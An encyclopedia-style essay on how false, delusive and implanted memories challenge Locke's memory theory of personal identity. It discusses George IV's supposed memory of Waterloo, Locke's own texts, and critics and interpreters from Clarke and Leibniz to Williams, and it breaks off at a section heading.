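# Delusive, Fabricated and Implanted Memories and the Memory Theory of Personal Identity

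## Memory, apparent memory and Locke's theory of the person

The memory theory of personal identity is an account of what makes someone the same person at different times. In its simplest form, the theory is that a person today is whoever did the things they now remember doing. It descends from the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704), and one of its oldest difficulties is that people sometimes seem to remember things they never did. In a famous case, George IV, King of the United Kingdom from 1820 to 1830, reportedly came to believe that he had fought at the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815.

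### George IV at Waterloo

George was not at the battle. According to the Royal Collection Trust's *Napoleonic Wars*, he had no practical military experience, although as Prince Regent he was the figurehead of the opposition to Napoleon and received wide credit for the alliance that won at Waterloo. He was at a dinner party in London when an officer brought news of the victory. Six years later the Duke of Wellington, who had commanded the British army at Waterloo, showed him round the battlefield. The King therefore had real memories of the battlefield and of much talk about the battle, but none of the fighting.

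The evidence for what George IV claimed is weaker than the story's fame suggests. About thirty years after the King's death, the novelist William Makepeace Thackeray wrote in *The Four Georges* that George "actually fancied" he had served in some campaigns and had led a charge of the German Legion at Waterloo under the name of General Brock. Thackeray called this certain but named no witness. He was also hostile to George, and in the same lecture he professes to find no man behind the wig and the padding. The essayist Max Beerbohm, in *King George the Fourth*, later questioned whether Thackeray's estimate of George had any factual value.

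Shane Leslie's biography *George the Fourth* (1926) gives a different version, in which the King claimed to have commanded a division. Leslie includes the claim among the "strange and delightful delusions" of the King's last illness, but adds that Wellington "had long sanctioned" it, which implies that George was making it well before he was dying. According to Leslie, the King's favourite sickbed memory was of another battle, the charge of the dragoons at Salamanca in Spain in 1812. Leslie names no source for any of this. *Personal Identity* (Hughes, 1975), a defence of Locke, cites Leslie's biography, and this may be one way the King entered the philosophers' argument.

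In a popular version of the story, the King describes his charge at dinner and turns to Wellington for confirmation, and the Duke replies that he has often heard His Majesty say so. The Duke carefully confirms that the King has told the story before, without saying whether the charge happened.

Thackeray and Leslie both thought George believed his own story, but Leslie's portrait of him gives some reason for doubt. His George is a gifted mimic who took every chance to tease Wellington, and Wellington complained of "a moral twist in him" that made it impossible to believe what he said at the moment. Such a man might well have told the story to see how the Duke would react. However, Leslie also reports that the failing King sometimes imagined he had ridden winning racehorses rather than just owned them, which is harder to explain as teasing. Most likely George told the story for years and believed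 it by the end, but neither writer was a witness, and a joke could have become a sincere belief at any point. The uncertainty matters little to philosophers, because their problem arises as long as someone could sincerely remember a battle they missed.

### Locke's account of a person

Locke set out his theory in a chapter he added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that he first settled what kind of thing a person is, then asked what keeps a person the same. A person, he wrote, is "a thinking intelligent Being", one able to reason, to reflect, and to recognise that it is still the same thinker on another day or in another place. Consciousness keeps such a being the same. As far as someone's consciousness can extend back to a past action or thought, "so far reaches the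 Identity of that Person".

This departed from the common view that a person lasts as long as an immaterial soul does. Locke also distinguished the person from what he called the "man", the living human animal. In his best-known example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings with it all the prince's thoughts. Locke held that the result is the same person as the prince, although neighbours looking at the body would call him the cobbler. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal identity* explains that even someone who now had Socrates' soul would not be the same person as Socrates unless he remembered Socrates' actions as his own. Knowing that Socrates drank hemlock, as any student of philosophy does, is not enough. One must seem to recall doing it oneself, and George IV is supposed to have had this kind of memory.

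Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions, and the merit or blame for them, to someone. He thought that if Socrates awake has no consciousness of what Socrates asleep was thinking, punishing the one for the other's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for his twin's deeds. But if remembering a deed makes someone its author, then a person who falsely remembers a murder deserves the murderer's punishment, a danger that Locke noticed.

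Scholars disagree about whether "consciousness" in these passages means memory, as Thomas Reid assumed in the eighteenth century, or something else, such as a single continuing centre of awareness. On the memory reading, a later person is the same as an earlier one because the later person remembers what the earlier one did or experienced. Philosophers call this the memory criterion, and it has had defenders and critics regardless of what Locke meant.

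The "because" in the memory criterion could mean two things. Memory could be good evidence of who someone is, as matching fingerprints are evidence that a suspect is the burglar. The match helps a detective identify him, but he would have been the burglar even if he had worn gloves. The memory criterion is the stronger claim that being the same person consists in remembering the earlier life. Interpreters disagree about which claim Locke was making. Lex Newman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that Locke wanted to clarify when we *judge* ourselves to be the same as some earlier person, not when we strictly *are* the same. Others take him to be describing what sameness of person is.

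If memory is only evidence of identity, a false memory can mislead people about who did something, but it doesn't change who did it. But if identity consists in memory, there is no independent fact about who did it. George's seeming to remember the charge would then make him the person who led it, unless a defender of the theory can find some reason to exclude that apparent memory.

### Two uses of "remember"

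An obvious reason is that George did not remember the charge but only thought he did. This reply depends on an ambiguity in the verb "remember". *Personal Identity*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, distinguishes a strong sense of the word from a weak one. In the strong sense, "remember" implies that the recollection is correct, apart from small details. If it turns out to be wrong, we say instead that the person only seemed to remember. In the weak sense, saying that someone remembers an event means only that they sincerely claim to remember it. A doctor who noted that the King "remembers Waterloo" might have been using the word in this weak sense, and would not have been making a historical error.

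An apparent memory is a state in which someone seems to remember an event, whether or not it happened to them. A genuine memory is an apparent memory that also meets whatever other conditions remembering requires. Truth is plausibly one of these conditions, and philosophers call an apparent memory veridical if it is true to what happened.

The memory criterion depends on which use of "remember" its defender has in mind. On the weak use, seeming to remember is enough, with no test of truth or cause. We can call this the apparent-memory criterion. Its one real attraction is that people can apply it to themselves by attending to what they seem to recall, without consulting anyone. But it also implies that George IV was the officer who led the charge at Waterloo, because he seemed to remember leading it, and it would imply the same of anyone else with that delusion. Two such people would each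 be identical with the officer but not with each other, which is absurd.

On the strong use, the criterion gives the right answer about George, who cannot remember leading a charge that he did not lead. The difficulty is how anyone can know this. As the Encyclopedia.com article observes, a person's inner conviction is no guide, and the evidence that counts seems to be evidence of whether that person was physically present. A historian would certainly check George's claim this way, following one human being through letters, diaries and dinner engagements to find out where the Prince Regent was on 18 June 1815. But following the Prince Regent from 1815 to the sickroom of 1830 already assumes that the two are the same man. The historian makes this identification without using the memory, and then relies on it to judge whether the memory is genuine.

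### Kinds of false memory

How serious a problem false memories pose for the memory theory depends partly on what has gone wrong with them. In *Illusions*, the Victorian psychologist James Sully separated recollections that distort a real event from those that are wholly invented. For questions about identity, it helps to divide them further by how the apparent memory relates to the event and to the person who experienced it.

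In some cases the apparently remembered event never happened. Sully knew a man who, as a child, had a vivid idea of having watched his baby brother being weaned. He pictured the weaning as a ceremony in which somebody carried the infant up a grassy hill and tossed him about. His family could not explain the idea, and he eventually decided that he must have dreamt it.

In other cases the event was real but happened to someone else. Sully often caught himself believing for a moment that he had visited the Great Exhibition of 1851, though he had never been. Friends had travelled to London to see it, and he could recall their descriptions and the excitement when they set out.

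The most common cases are probably those in which someone remembers a real event from their own life inaccurately. In another of Sully's examples, a man loses a valuable scarf-pin, and his wife remarks that a certain servant may have taken it. Later he says that he remembers the servant stealing it. He did lose the pin, but his memory of the loss now includes a theft that was only a guess.

The apparent-memory criterion goes wrong in a different way for each of three kinds of false memory. If the remembered event never happened, there is no earlier person for the rememberer to be, so the criterion identifies nobody. If the event belongs to someone else's past, the criterion identifies the wrong person, which should worry a defender of Locke most. If the event belongs to the rememberer's own past but is remembered in a distorted form, the criterion identifies the right person but may still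 get the deed wrong. For example, a man who remembers striking the first blow in a fight, when he struck the second, is right about who he is but wrong about a detail that would matter to a court.

George IV's apparent memory of Waterloo is hard to classify. He may have taken over the experience of an officer who really led a German Legion cavalry charge there, or he may have seemed to remember a charge by a General Brock who was not at the battle, in which case the memory matched no real event. He could not have found out which by examining the memory more closely. His apparent memory of Salamanca is easier to classify, because the dragoons did charge there and he was not among them.

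Sully saw that these errors do not all bear on identity in the same way. He argued that mistaking a dream for a waking experience need not confuse our sense of who we are, because our dreams are part of our own experience. But to imagine that we saw what we only heard or read about is "clearly to confuse the boundaries of our identity". Sully was writing about people's idea of themselves, and he deliberately left open whether there is anything more to a self than that. His remark therefore supports the modest conclusion that false memory can give people a wrong picture of their own past. Someone who holds that identity consists in memory has to say whether false memory can also affect who a person is.

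False memories also differ in origin. Some are delusional memories, apparent memories that a person remains convinced of despite contrary evidence. Sully mentions a patient who came to believe that the good luck a fortune-teller had once foretold had actually arrived. Others are confabulations, false or ungrounded accounts of the past that a person gives without meaning to deceive. For example, a man with severe amnesia who has spent the week in a hospital bed might say that he spent yesterday busy at the office. The next day, he may tell a different story with equal confidence.

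A third source is suggestion, where something another person says becomes part of the recollection. The scarf-pin is an example, since the wife only offered a conjecture and did not intend to alter her husband's memory. Deliberate implantation differs in that someone intends the result. An interviewer who knows it never happened might tell a woman that her parents remember her getting lost in a department store when she was five, and keep asking about it until she begins to picture the aisles. If she comes to seem to remember the episode, she has an implanted memory, one produced by another person's intervention rather than by the event it represents.

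These four are not the only possibilities. Schacter and Dodson (2001), in *Misattribution, false recognition and the sins of memory*, describe a scheme in which suggestibility and misattribution are two of seven basic failings of memory, and they connect misattribution with people recognising episodes that never occurred. Sully's trip to the Exhibition looks like everyday misattribution, in which a healthy man briefly mistook a story he had been told for something he had seen. The origin of a false memory also doesn't settle what is wrong with it. A person who seems to remember a robbery that a stranger committed may have a delusion, may have read about the crime too many times, or may have been questioned through the night by an insistent detective. The apparent-memory criterion would treat all three cases alike and identify the person with the robber in each.

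Sully thought that people could not tell their true recollections from false ones by inspection, at least where the false image is vivid enough. He compared them to a buyer in a market where imitation jet is mixed with the real thing and there is no ready test to tell the two apart. He also noted that many of our earliest recollections may be of things that really happened to us, yet owe their existence to what our parents told us afterwards. A check for truth would not exclude such apparent memories, since they are accurate and even concern the right person, but it is doubtful whether anyone who has one is remembering. These cases raise the questions of which apparent memories may count towards identity, and whether anyone can pick them out without already knowing who is who.

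## Locke on being conscious of acts one never did

Locke knew that false memory was a problem for his theory. In section 13 of *Of Identity and Diversity*, the chapter of the *Essay* that contains the theory, he briefly admits that a mind might seem to itself to have done something it never did, and he trusts God to stop anyone from being rewarded or punished by mistake. Readers still disagree about whether this admission is consistent with the rest of the chapter.

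### Section 13 step by step

In section 13, Locke asks whether a person could remain the same if their "thinking substance", meaning whatever does the thinking in them, changed. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that only immaterial substances, or souls, can think. He replies that nobody can settle this without knowing what such substances are and whether "the consciousness of past actions" can pass from one to another. Dan Kaufman, in *Locke's Theory of Identity*, describes this as modesty about what we can know. When we look inward we find hunger, tiredness and various colours, but never the soul that has them, so for all we can tell one soul may have replaced another many times. Locke leaves it to those who think a person's identity depends on their soul to explain why the same consciousness could not continue through such a change.

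Locke holds that consciousness of a past action is "a present representation of a past action", a new thought about an old deed. He denies that being conscious of a past theft means having again the same act of awareness that accompanied it. If it did mean that, someone who did not commit the theft could never be conscious of it, because Locke says earlier in the chapter that a thought perishes the moment it begins, so no thought can exist at two different times.

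A present thought about a past action can be wrong. Locke asks why a mind might not have represented to it, "as done by itself, what it never did", whether the deed never happened or some other agent did it. He compares such representations with dreams, which we take for true while we are dreaming. Someone who dreams of committing a murder may, during the dream, be as convinced that he did it as a real murderer is.

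Locke says only that this is hard to rule out "from the nature of things", not that it ever happens to a waking mind. Until we understand thinking substances better, he says, our best assurance that it doesn't happen is the goodness of God. Where his creatures' happiness or misery depends on it, God will not transfer the consciousness that brings reward or punishment from one creature to another "by a fatal error of theirs". The error would be the creatures' because they would take someone else's deed for their own, and fatal because Locke has in mind the Last Judgment, where the sentence lasts for ever.

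The assurance must be limited. God evidently lets people have ordinary delusions, and Locke knew this, since he mentions the "Reveries of a crazy Brain" elsewhere in the *Essay*. His argument allows that George IV could have gone on believing he had charged at Waterloo, provided that God did not count the charge for or against him at the final judgment.

After appealing to God, Locke returns to his original question and answers that if the same consciousness can pass from one thinking substance to another, then "two thinking substances may make but one person". Preserving the consciousness preserves the person, whatever happens to the substance. Within a few lines, Locke has treated the transfer of consciousness both as a disaster that God must prevent and as a way for one person to continue to exist.

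### Noah's flood and the overflowing Thames

In section 16 Locke writes as if the danger did not exist. He says that if he had the same consciousness of seeing the ark and Noah's flood as of seeing the Thames overflow last winter, he could no more doubt that he was the self who saw the flood than that he was the self who saw the Thames overflow. If this consciousness made a deed done a thousand years ago his, he would be "as justly accountable" for it as for what he did a moment ago.

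Locke concludes that a man in 1694 who vividly remembered the ark would have been present at the flood. He does not ask where the man's consciousness of it came from, though most of us would suspect he had been reading Genesis. Locke reasons the same way about other cases. If Socrates and the present mayor of Queinborough share the same consciousness, they are the same person. Anyone who finds himself conscious of an action of Nestor, one of the Greeks at the siege of Troy, "then finds himself the same person with Nestor".

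Locke had also met a man who held a post of some importance, had a reputation for good sense, and believed that his soul had once been Socrates'. On Locke's view, the soul alone would not make him Socrates, because he remembered nothing of Socrates' life. Locke does not consider what he would have had to say if the man had begun to remember drinking the hemlock.

Together with section 13, these passages lead to a conclusion that Locke rejects:

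1. Having the same consciousness as whoever did a deed is enough to make someone the person who did it.
2. One thinking substance could receive the consciousness of a crime that another committed.
3. The recipient would then be the person who committed the crime.
4. Punishing the person who committed a crime is just.
5. So punishing the recipient would be just, and no error.

Yet Locke calls it a fatal error. Either he contradicts himself or he does not hold the first premise, which we can call the simple view. Locke insists that we have no reason to care what becomes of a substance apart from the consciousness joined to it, so on his view a bare soul has no interests that a punishment could harm. He therefore can't explain the error by saying that an innocent soul would suffer along with the right person.

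Locke deals with missing memories much better than with false ones. He says that a human court may punish a man for what he did when drunk, because it can prove the deed and the man cannot prove that he was unconscious of it. But on the "Great Day", Locke thinks, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of. All persons will be conscious that they committed the deeds for which they are sentenced, and this will justify the sentence. This protects people who have forgotten their deeds, but not a man with a false consciousness of murder. He would agree with his sentence, so Locke needs God to make sure that he never has such a consciousness.

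### Owning a deed and judging that one did it

According to Shelley Weinberg's *The Metaphysical Fact of Consciousness in Locke's Theory of Personal Identity*, J. L. Mackie and Antony Flew thought section 13 exposes an inconsistency in Locke. Other readers have tried to resolve it by reinterpreting "same consciousness" or the purpose of the whole theory.

Kenneth Winkler bases his reading on Locke's legal vocabulary. In section 26 Locke writes that a person "owns and imputes to itself past actions", and is no more concerned in those it cannot appropriate than if nobody had ever done them. On Winkler's reading, as Weinberg reports it, the self has a "certain authority over its own constitution", and a past deed is mine if my consciousness reveals it to me as mine. This fits Locke's interest in responsibility. On this reading, criminals cannot escape responsibility by choosing to disown a crime,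 because they do not control what their consciousness reveals to them.

But people can sincerely accept as their own deeds they never did, and on this reading they would be answerable for them. In a 2011 survey of the debate in *Philosophy Compass*, Weinberg observes that a human court might be able to use a theory that sometimes gives this result, since nobody expects its verdicts to be perfect. Divine justice, however, is supposed to correct such mistakes.

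Winkler saw this difficulty. He suggests that in section 13 Locke is hinting at something beneath our awareness that God may know better than we do, and that would distinguish "the real self" from the self each of us believes in. This would explain how a transfer could be an error. But acknowledging a deed as one's own would then no longer be enough to make it so, which gives up much of what made the reading distinctive. To supply the facts that God would know, Winkler proposes linking successive stages of a substance. He calls this proposal Lockean but does not claim that Locke held it. Weinberg objects that Locke would never have given substance this role.

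Newman removes the contradiction by taking Locke to describe only our judgements about who we are. Locke can then admit false memories, since the man with the transferred memory judges that he is the murderer and is wrong. Newman claims that this lets us take Locke's remarks about non-veridical memory at face value, without "saddling him with a glaring philosophical mistake". Some of Locke's phrasing supports this reading because it is about what someone would believe. He "could no more doubt" that he saw the flood, and the man conscious of Nestor's actions "finds himself" the same person as Nestor.

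Other sentences are harder to read this way. Locke also writes that a being conscious of what it does now and of what it did before "is the same person to whom they both belong", and he says the question is what *makes* the same person. Boeker (2021), in *Locke on Persons and Personal Identity*, takes the whole chapter to be mainly about what it is for things of various kinds to persist. Locke clearly explains this for atoms, oaks and horses, and it would be odd if he switched to the psychology of judgement when he came to persons. Newman's reading also leaves the main question open. If the man's judgement is false, some fact must make it false, and Locke would not have told us what that fact is.

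### A fact behind the memory

Galen Strawson argues that Locke never held the simple view, which Strawson calls the radical theory. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the radical theory makes an unjust transfer of consciousness impossible, because anyone who receives the consciousness of a crime becomes the person to whom the crime belongs. Locke thought unjust transfers were possible, and Strawson refuses to believe that Locke made so gross a mistake as to hold both views.

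Strawson's solution is to distinguish two things Locke might mean by a thinking substance. One is the soul that does a person's thinking, and a transfer of consciousness between souls could leave the person the same. The other is the person, and a transfer between persons would make one responsible for another's crimes. God's goodness needs to rule out only the second kind of transfer. This commits Locke to something like what Sydney Shoemaker later called quasi-memory, in which someone recalls another person's experience from the inside.

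This solution needs a way of telling persons apart that does not depend on consciousness alone, and Strawson finds it in the life of a human being. Everything a human being has done or experienced forms a definite set, and they are answerable for exactly those deeds in the set that they are still conscious of. A person in Locke's legal and moral sense is therefore one aspect of a human being. The account gives the right answer about George IV because the set of things he did includes no cavalry charge.

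It also excludes what Strawson calls a "stew-pot person", someone who has received a thousand experiences from a thousand people of different sexes and characters. The radical theory would have to count this recipient as one person with all those pasts, an idea Strawson considers incoherent.

The reviewer agrees that Locke must have set some limit on the deeds a person can acquire, but doubts that this is it. One objection is that if "thinking substance" can mean a person, then persons seem to be substances rather than aspects of something else. Alston and Bennett (1988), in *Locke on People and Substances*, point out that Locke's definition already suggests this, since a "thinking intelligent being" surely belongs among the things that have properties. Another is that Strawson lets the stuff John is made of change completely over time, so it is unclear why the set of John's deeds should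 have sharp boundaries.

The most damaging objection concerns the prince and the cobbler. If the deeds a person can be accountable for are those done in the life of a human being, the person who wakes in the cobbler's body should answer for the cobbler's deeds, but Locke says that he is accountable "only for the prince's actions". Strawson replies that Locke's theory is about actual people, not body-swapping, but the reviewer points out that Locke expected something similar to happen to all actual people at the resurrection, when they may well have different bodies.

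Strawson's definition of Locke's central term raises a further difficulty. In the postface to his book, he explains that anyone who is conscious of an action, in Locke's special sense, is necessarily the person whose action it was. In *'The Secrets of All Hearts'*, Strawson (2015) adds that nothing can lie within the consciousness of more than one person. On this definition a false memory of murder is not consciousness of murder, and the simple view becomes harmless. But Locke trusts God not to transfer "that consciousness which draws reward or punishment with it". He seems to be using "consciousness" for the very thing that, on Strawson's definition, could never be transferred to the wrong person.

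Weinberg proposes that Locke used "consciousness" in two senses, for a passing state in which I am aware of myself as thinking or remembering, and for the continuing self of which I am then aware. Her best evidence is section 25, where Locke says that the self has existed "in a continued duration more than one instant" and speaks of "the same continued consciousness". She compares this with his account of animals. A horse stays the same horse because one life continues while its matter changes, and Locke thinks we can know this without knowing what life ultimately is. Similarly, one consciousness might continue through sleep and forgetting, and God could know that it had continued even when we could not.

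Weinberg can then explain how a transfer would produce false memory. She thinks that for Locke, memories probably depend on traces in the brain, while consciousness makes the thoughts it accompanies feel like one's own. If God joined my consciousness to a murderer's mind and body, I would experience the murderer's thoughts as mine and feel concern for what he did, as if I had been there. Punishing me would be a real error, because my continuing consciousness was elsewhere when the murder took place. As Weinberg points out, if consciousness were just whatever we now remember as our own, none of our memories could be false.

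Weinberg admits that some passages are difficult for her reading. The hardest may be Locke's case of two consciousnesses that share one body, one by day and the other by night, because there he seems to treat a lack of consciousness as simple forgetting. The case of the prince is also difficult, because if his memories are traces in his brain, they should stay behind when his soul moves to the cobbler's body. Weinberg suggests that his "princely thoughts" need only be whatever thoughts he has there and experiences as the prince's, but Locke says that the soul carries with it "the consciousness of the prince's past life". Locke also never explains what a continuing consciousness is, so on her reading there is a fact for God to consult, but we learn little about what it is.

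Don Garrett also defends Locke's consistency, and Weinberg credits him with the view that Lockean memory consists in causal traces in the brain. This suggests a simpler defence. Locke's chapter on memory describes memory as a power "to revive Perceptions, which it has once had", and his chapter on identity describes repeating the idea of a past action "with the same consciousness it had of it at first". A mind can revive or repeat only what it has had before. George IV never had a perception of leading a charge that he could revive, so his apparent memory would not give him the same consciousness as an officer who led one.

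I find this the most natural reading of Locke's words about remembering, but the puzzle remains. If God moved a genuine trace of a murder into another mind, the revived perception would be the original one, and Locke's closing remark implies that the murderer would have moved with it. If God produced only a likeness, the recipient would be innocent, but then Locke should not have said that consciousness had been transferred. The definition also requires the mind to revive perceptions that *it* once had, so we must already know whether it is the same mind. Joseph Butler later made a similar complaint against the whole theory.

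### Clarke and Collins on borrowed consciousness

Boeker distinguishes whether sameness of consciousness is necessary for being the same person from whether it is sufficient. Missing memories bear on whether it is necessary, and false memories on whether it is sufficient. Several of Locke's early critics saw that sufficiency was the more serious problem for him.

Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher, raised it between 1706 and 1708 in a public exchange about whether matter can think. His opponent was Anthony Collins, who had been a friend of Locke in Locke's last years. Collins thought matter might think, so he had to explain how a person could last while the particles of the brain were replaced. He answered that we keep our memories by going over them, which imprints them on the new particles, and that we gradually forget the ones we don't go over.

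Clarke replied that a man whose matter had completely changed would then be conscious of deeds that a different substance had done, and that it could not be just to punish him for them. He argued that God could give a similar consciousness to several newly created men, or to any number of men now living, without making them one person. Nor would it be just to punish them all for a deed that only one of them, or perhaps none of them, had done. Clarke used this last case to turn Locke's comparison with dreams into an objection. If God could make anyone conscious of a deed, whether or not it was ever done, then that consciousness is not enough to establish who is guilty.

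Collins answered with cases in which consciousness of an act is missing. He argued that if I am accused of a murder I have no consciousness of committing, I cannot attribute it to myself. He also held that if I kill a man in an hour's frenzy and then recover with no consciousness of having done it, the madman and the sober man are as distinct as any two people. This reply is faithful to Locke but does not answer Clarke's point, because even if lacking consciousness of a murder excuses me, it does not follow that having it makes me guilty.

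Collins could have made a better reply from his own account of the brain. Ordinarily, each new imprint comes from an older one, in a series that began with the deed. Clarke's newly created men would have the thought without any such series behind it. Clarke could have answered that God might copy the imprint itself into a hundred brains. Collins would then have needed a further reason to deny that all hundred were the same man. The exchange ended with Clarke's *Fourth Defence*.

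### Leibniz and Edwards on duplicates

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz discussed Locke's *Essay* chapter by chapter in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704 but not published until 1765. He was more sympathetic to Locke than Clarke was. As Weinberg notes, he agreed that consciousness matters to being the same person but insisted on a "real identity" beneath it, which for him was the identity of a substance. In his view, someone may appear to be the same self as an earlier person, but they are the same person only if the appearance is true.

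Leibniz discussed false memory directly. If an illness wiped out part of my past, he thought, other people could tell me what I had done, and I could justly be punished on their testimony. He conceded that they might conspire to deceive me, just as I might deceive myself by taking a dream or the effect of an illness for a real event, but he held that no such error could arise in relation to God. So Leibniz, like Locke, relied on God to keep the final judgement accurate, but unlike Locke he could say what facts it had to match.

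He also asked Locke's followers to imagine another globe, indistinguishable from the Earth, on which each of us has a counterpart with the same appearances and the same states of consciousness. If consciousness settles who is the same person, nothing seems to make my counterpart and me two persons rather than one. A Lockean can reply that two similar consciousnesses are still two, as two similar lives are. But then something other than what they are like from the inside must make them two, and Weinberg's reading includes a fact of that kind while the simple view does not.

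The American theologian Jonathan Edwards at first admired Locke's account, but in a later entry of his notebook *The Mind* he called it a mistake to place personal identity in sameness of consciousness, if that means having the same ideas with a sense of having had them before. Edwards wrote that God could annihilate him and then create another being with all his ideas, who would seem to remember having had them. He thought he would have no reason to fear what this being might suffer. God could also make two such beings, each ignorant of the other, one in happiness and the other in torment. If each were the same person as Edwards, they would have to be the same person as each other.

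Edwards's appeal to fear is less decisive than it looks. On Kaufman's reading, Locke's links of consciousness run from the present to the past, because we are not conscious of what we have yet to do. The theory would then determine what the replica must answer for, but not what Edwards should dread. It would still imply that both replicas must answer for Edwards's sins, and the contradiction between them remains. In *Original Sin* (1758), Edwards kept consciousness as one essential part of personal identity and held that its continuance depends wholly on what God establishes. He thus made God's decision part of what determines personal identity, whereas Locke had relied on God to prevent wrongful transfers of consciousness.

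Clarke and Leibniz were surely right that something must distinguish a true consciousness of the past from a false one, but it need not be a soul. Nobody can check whether George IV has the same soul as an officer at Waterloo, and even if he did, Locke could still ask why that should make the officer's deeds his. Boeker traces much of the opposition to Locke to deeper disagreements about whether matter can think and whether the soul always thinks. Readers who don't share these critics' views about the soul can accept their examples without accepting their appeal to it.

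Later followers of Locke have tried other remedies. The psychological account that Derek Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes a rule against branching, under which continuity of memory and character preserves identity only if it does not lead to two people at once. This rule deals with Edwards's pair of replicas, but does not by itself solve the problem of a single false memory with no rival claimant. Suppose that an officer of the German Legion died leading a charge at Waterloo, and that George IV later came to seem to remember leading it. George would have no rival, so a Lockean could deny that he was the officer only by finding something wrong with the memory, which George had pieced together from a tour of the battlefield and other men's talk.

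## Why an apparent memory must be true and caused by the event

If seeming to remember were enough for identity, George IV would have been in two places on the day of Waterloo. To see why, let K be the old King, R the Prince Regent, who was in England that day, and C an officer who led a cavalry charge at the battle. K remembers R's doings, such as hearing news of the victory over dinner, and he also seems to remember leading C's charge. On the apparent-memory criterion, anyone who seems to remember doing what someone did is that person. The argument then runs:

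1. K remembers doing what R did, so K is R.
2. K seems to remember doing what C did, so K is C.
3. If K is R and K is C, then R is C.
4. But R was in England while C was charging in Belgium, so R is not C.

Step 3 relies on identity being symmetric (if K is R, then R is K) and transitive (if R is K and K is C, then R is C). A defender of the criterion could avoid the conclusion only by denying that the old King had been the Prince Regent. But K seems to remember the dinner just as he seems to remember the charge, and the criterion provides no other test for favouring one apparent memory over the other.

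If nobody led such a charge, there is no C and no contradiction, and K's apparent memory links him to no one. Whether the criterion makes K an officer at Waterloo therefore depends on what happened at the battle, even if his state of mind is the same either way.

Wiggins (1976), in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, imagines an everyday case in which he thinks he remembers locking his back door, but a neighbour locked it after he left. If apparently remembering an action is enough to make someone the person who did it, Wiggins is the neighbour. Later he begins to doubt that he locked the door, though he remembers having been sure that he did. This memory links him to his earlier self, whose false memory links him to the neighbour, so Wiggins would still be the neighbour even while doubting that he locked the door. Wiggins points out that counting only very vivid or stable recollections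 would not help, because a false one could be just as vivid.

A defender might say instead that seeming to remember one door or one cavalry charge is not enough to make anyone the same person. Wiggins's version of the criterion requires a "sufficiency" of recollections, joined in overlapping chains. This requirement deals with isolated mistakes, but not with someone who seems to remember a large part of another person's life.

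### Flew and Hughes on mistaken memories

Antony Flew made mistaken memory claims a standard objection to Locke. In *Locke And The Problem Of Personal Identity* (1951), Flew credited Locke with seeing that the problem was important and that strange cases were relevant to it, but attacked his solution. Williams writes in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that Flew emphasised the difference between really remembering an event and only claiming to, which is like the difference between knowing something and claiming to know it.

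Locke's criterion has to be about remembering *doing* the deed, not remembering that someone did it. Flew's wording misses this distinction, because in his version X and Y are the same person if X can remember Y's doing something. Williams replies that we can remember a brother joining the army without being that brother. Wiggins adds that he remembers Hitler's invasion of Russia, and a speech in which Field Marshal Montgomery reminisced about winning the battle of Alamein, so by Flew's test he would be both men.

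The correction makes Flew's point about mistakes harder to avoid. If X really remembers doing something, then X did it, and Williams calls a criterion worded this way a tautology. To give the criterion some content, he rewords it to cover whatever X *claims* to remember doing. But it then also covers false claims, and K is once again both R and C.

Hughes replied in *Personal Identity* that Locke's theory needed no fundamental changes, and that the problems Flew and Butler had raised "can be made to disappear". Flew disagreed in a 1977 reply, also called *Personal Identity*, which cites four sections of Locke's chapter, including those on Noah's flood and the mayor of Queinborough. In a note, Flew asks readers to use a later version of the 1951 paper, which he had amended to meet an objection from Williams, presumably the one about the brother.

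Whether Hughes was right depends on what counts as a fundamental change. A defender of Locke can require that an apparent memory be true and caused by the event. This excludes George IV's false memory and leaves most ordinary memories unaffected. But on the amended theory, if Locke vividly seemed to remember Noah's flood, he ought to doubt that he saw it and ask what caused the apparent memory. The amended theory may well be better than Locke's, but it makes identity depend on facts that a person's own consciousness may not reveal.

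### Charles and Guy Fawkes

Requiring truth is the simpler of the two changes, but it is ambiguous. If K's apparent memory is true only when K himself led the charge, we have to know whether K is the person who led it before we can apply the test. If it is true whenever somebody led such a charge and it went as K pictures it, we can apply the test without knowing that. But K might then pass without having led the charge, because an old king who had heard enough from the officers who were there could get every detail right.

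Williams's best-known case shows how accurate a person's apparent memories could be. A man called Charles wakes up with a changed character, no longer remembers his own past, and claims to remember a different one. We would normally check such claims by finding out whether Charles was present at the events, but that doesn't help here. If he was there, he is remembering in the ordinary way; otherwise, nothing supports his claims. In Williams's case, however, everything Charles says fits the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Historians can confirm many of the details. Others can't be checked but are plausible, and some explain things that had puzzled the historians.

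According to Williams, we could say that Charles has become very like Fawkes and has somehow come to know all about him. He admits that it is tempting to say instead that Charles has become Fawkes, and thinks the newspapers certainly would. Williams calls Charles's knowledge clairvoyance, and concedes that the word explains very little. It means only that Charles knows what other people know from evidence, but knows it "by no means", that is, without evidence or any other source.

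Williams then supposes that the same thing happens to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers cannot both be Fawkes, just as Edwards's two replicas could not both be Edwards, and there is no reason to pick one brother over the other. It seems best to say that each has become like Fawkes. Williams asks why, if so, we should say anything more about Charles when he is the only one affected.

Williams accepts that the case of two brothers proves nothing about the case of one, since a difference in numbers might matter. He argues that calling Charles "the same person" as Fawkes would add nothing to calling him exactly similar. Two men living in the same house is different from their living in exactly similar houses, but saying that two men have the same character means only that their characters are exactly alike. Williams thinks that only the body can give content to the distinction between the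 same person and an exactly similar one, and he concludes that being the same person requires having the same body.

The case doesn't support such a strong conclusion. As Williams remarks, we know only that Charles's claims fit Fawkes's life. A student's answers can fit the marking scheme because he knows the subject, stole the scheme or guessed well, and we can't tell which from how good the fit is. It likewise matters whether any trace of Fawkes's experiences has reached Charles. If none has, Charles only resembles Fawkes. A trace would link them by more than resemblance, and that link need not be a shared body.

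### Martin and Deutscher's analysis of remembering

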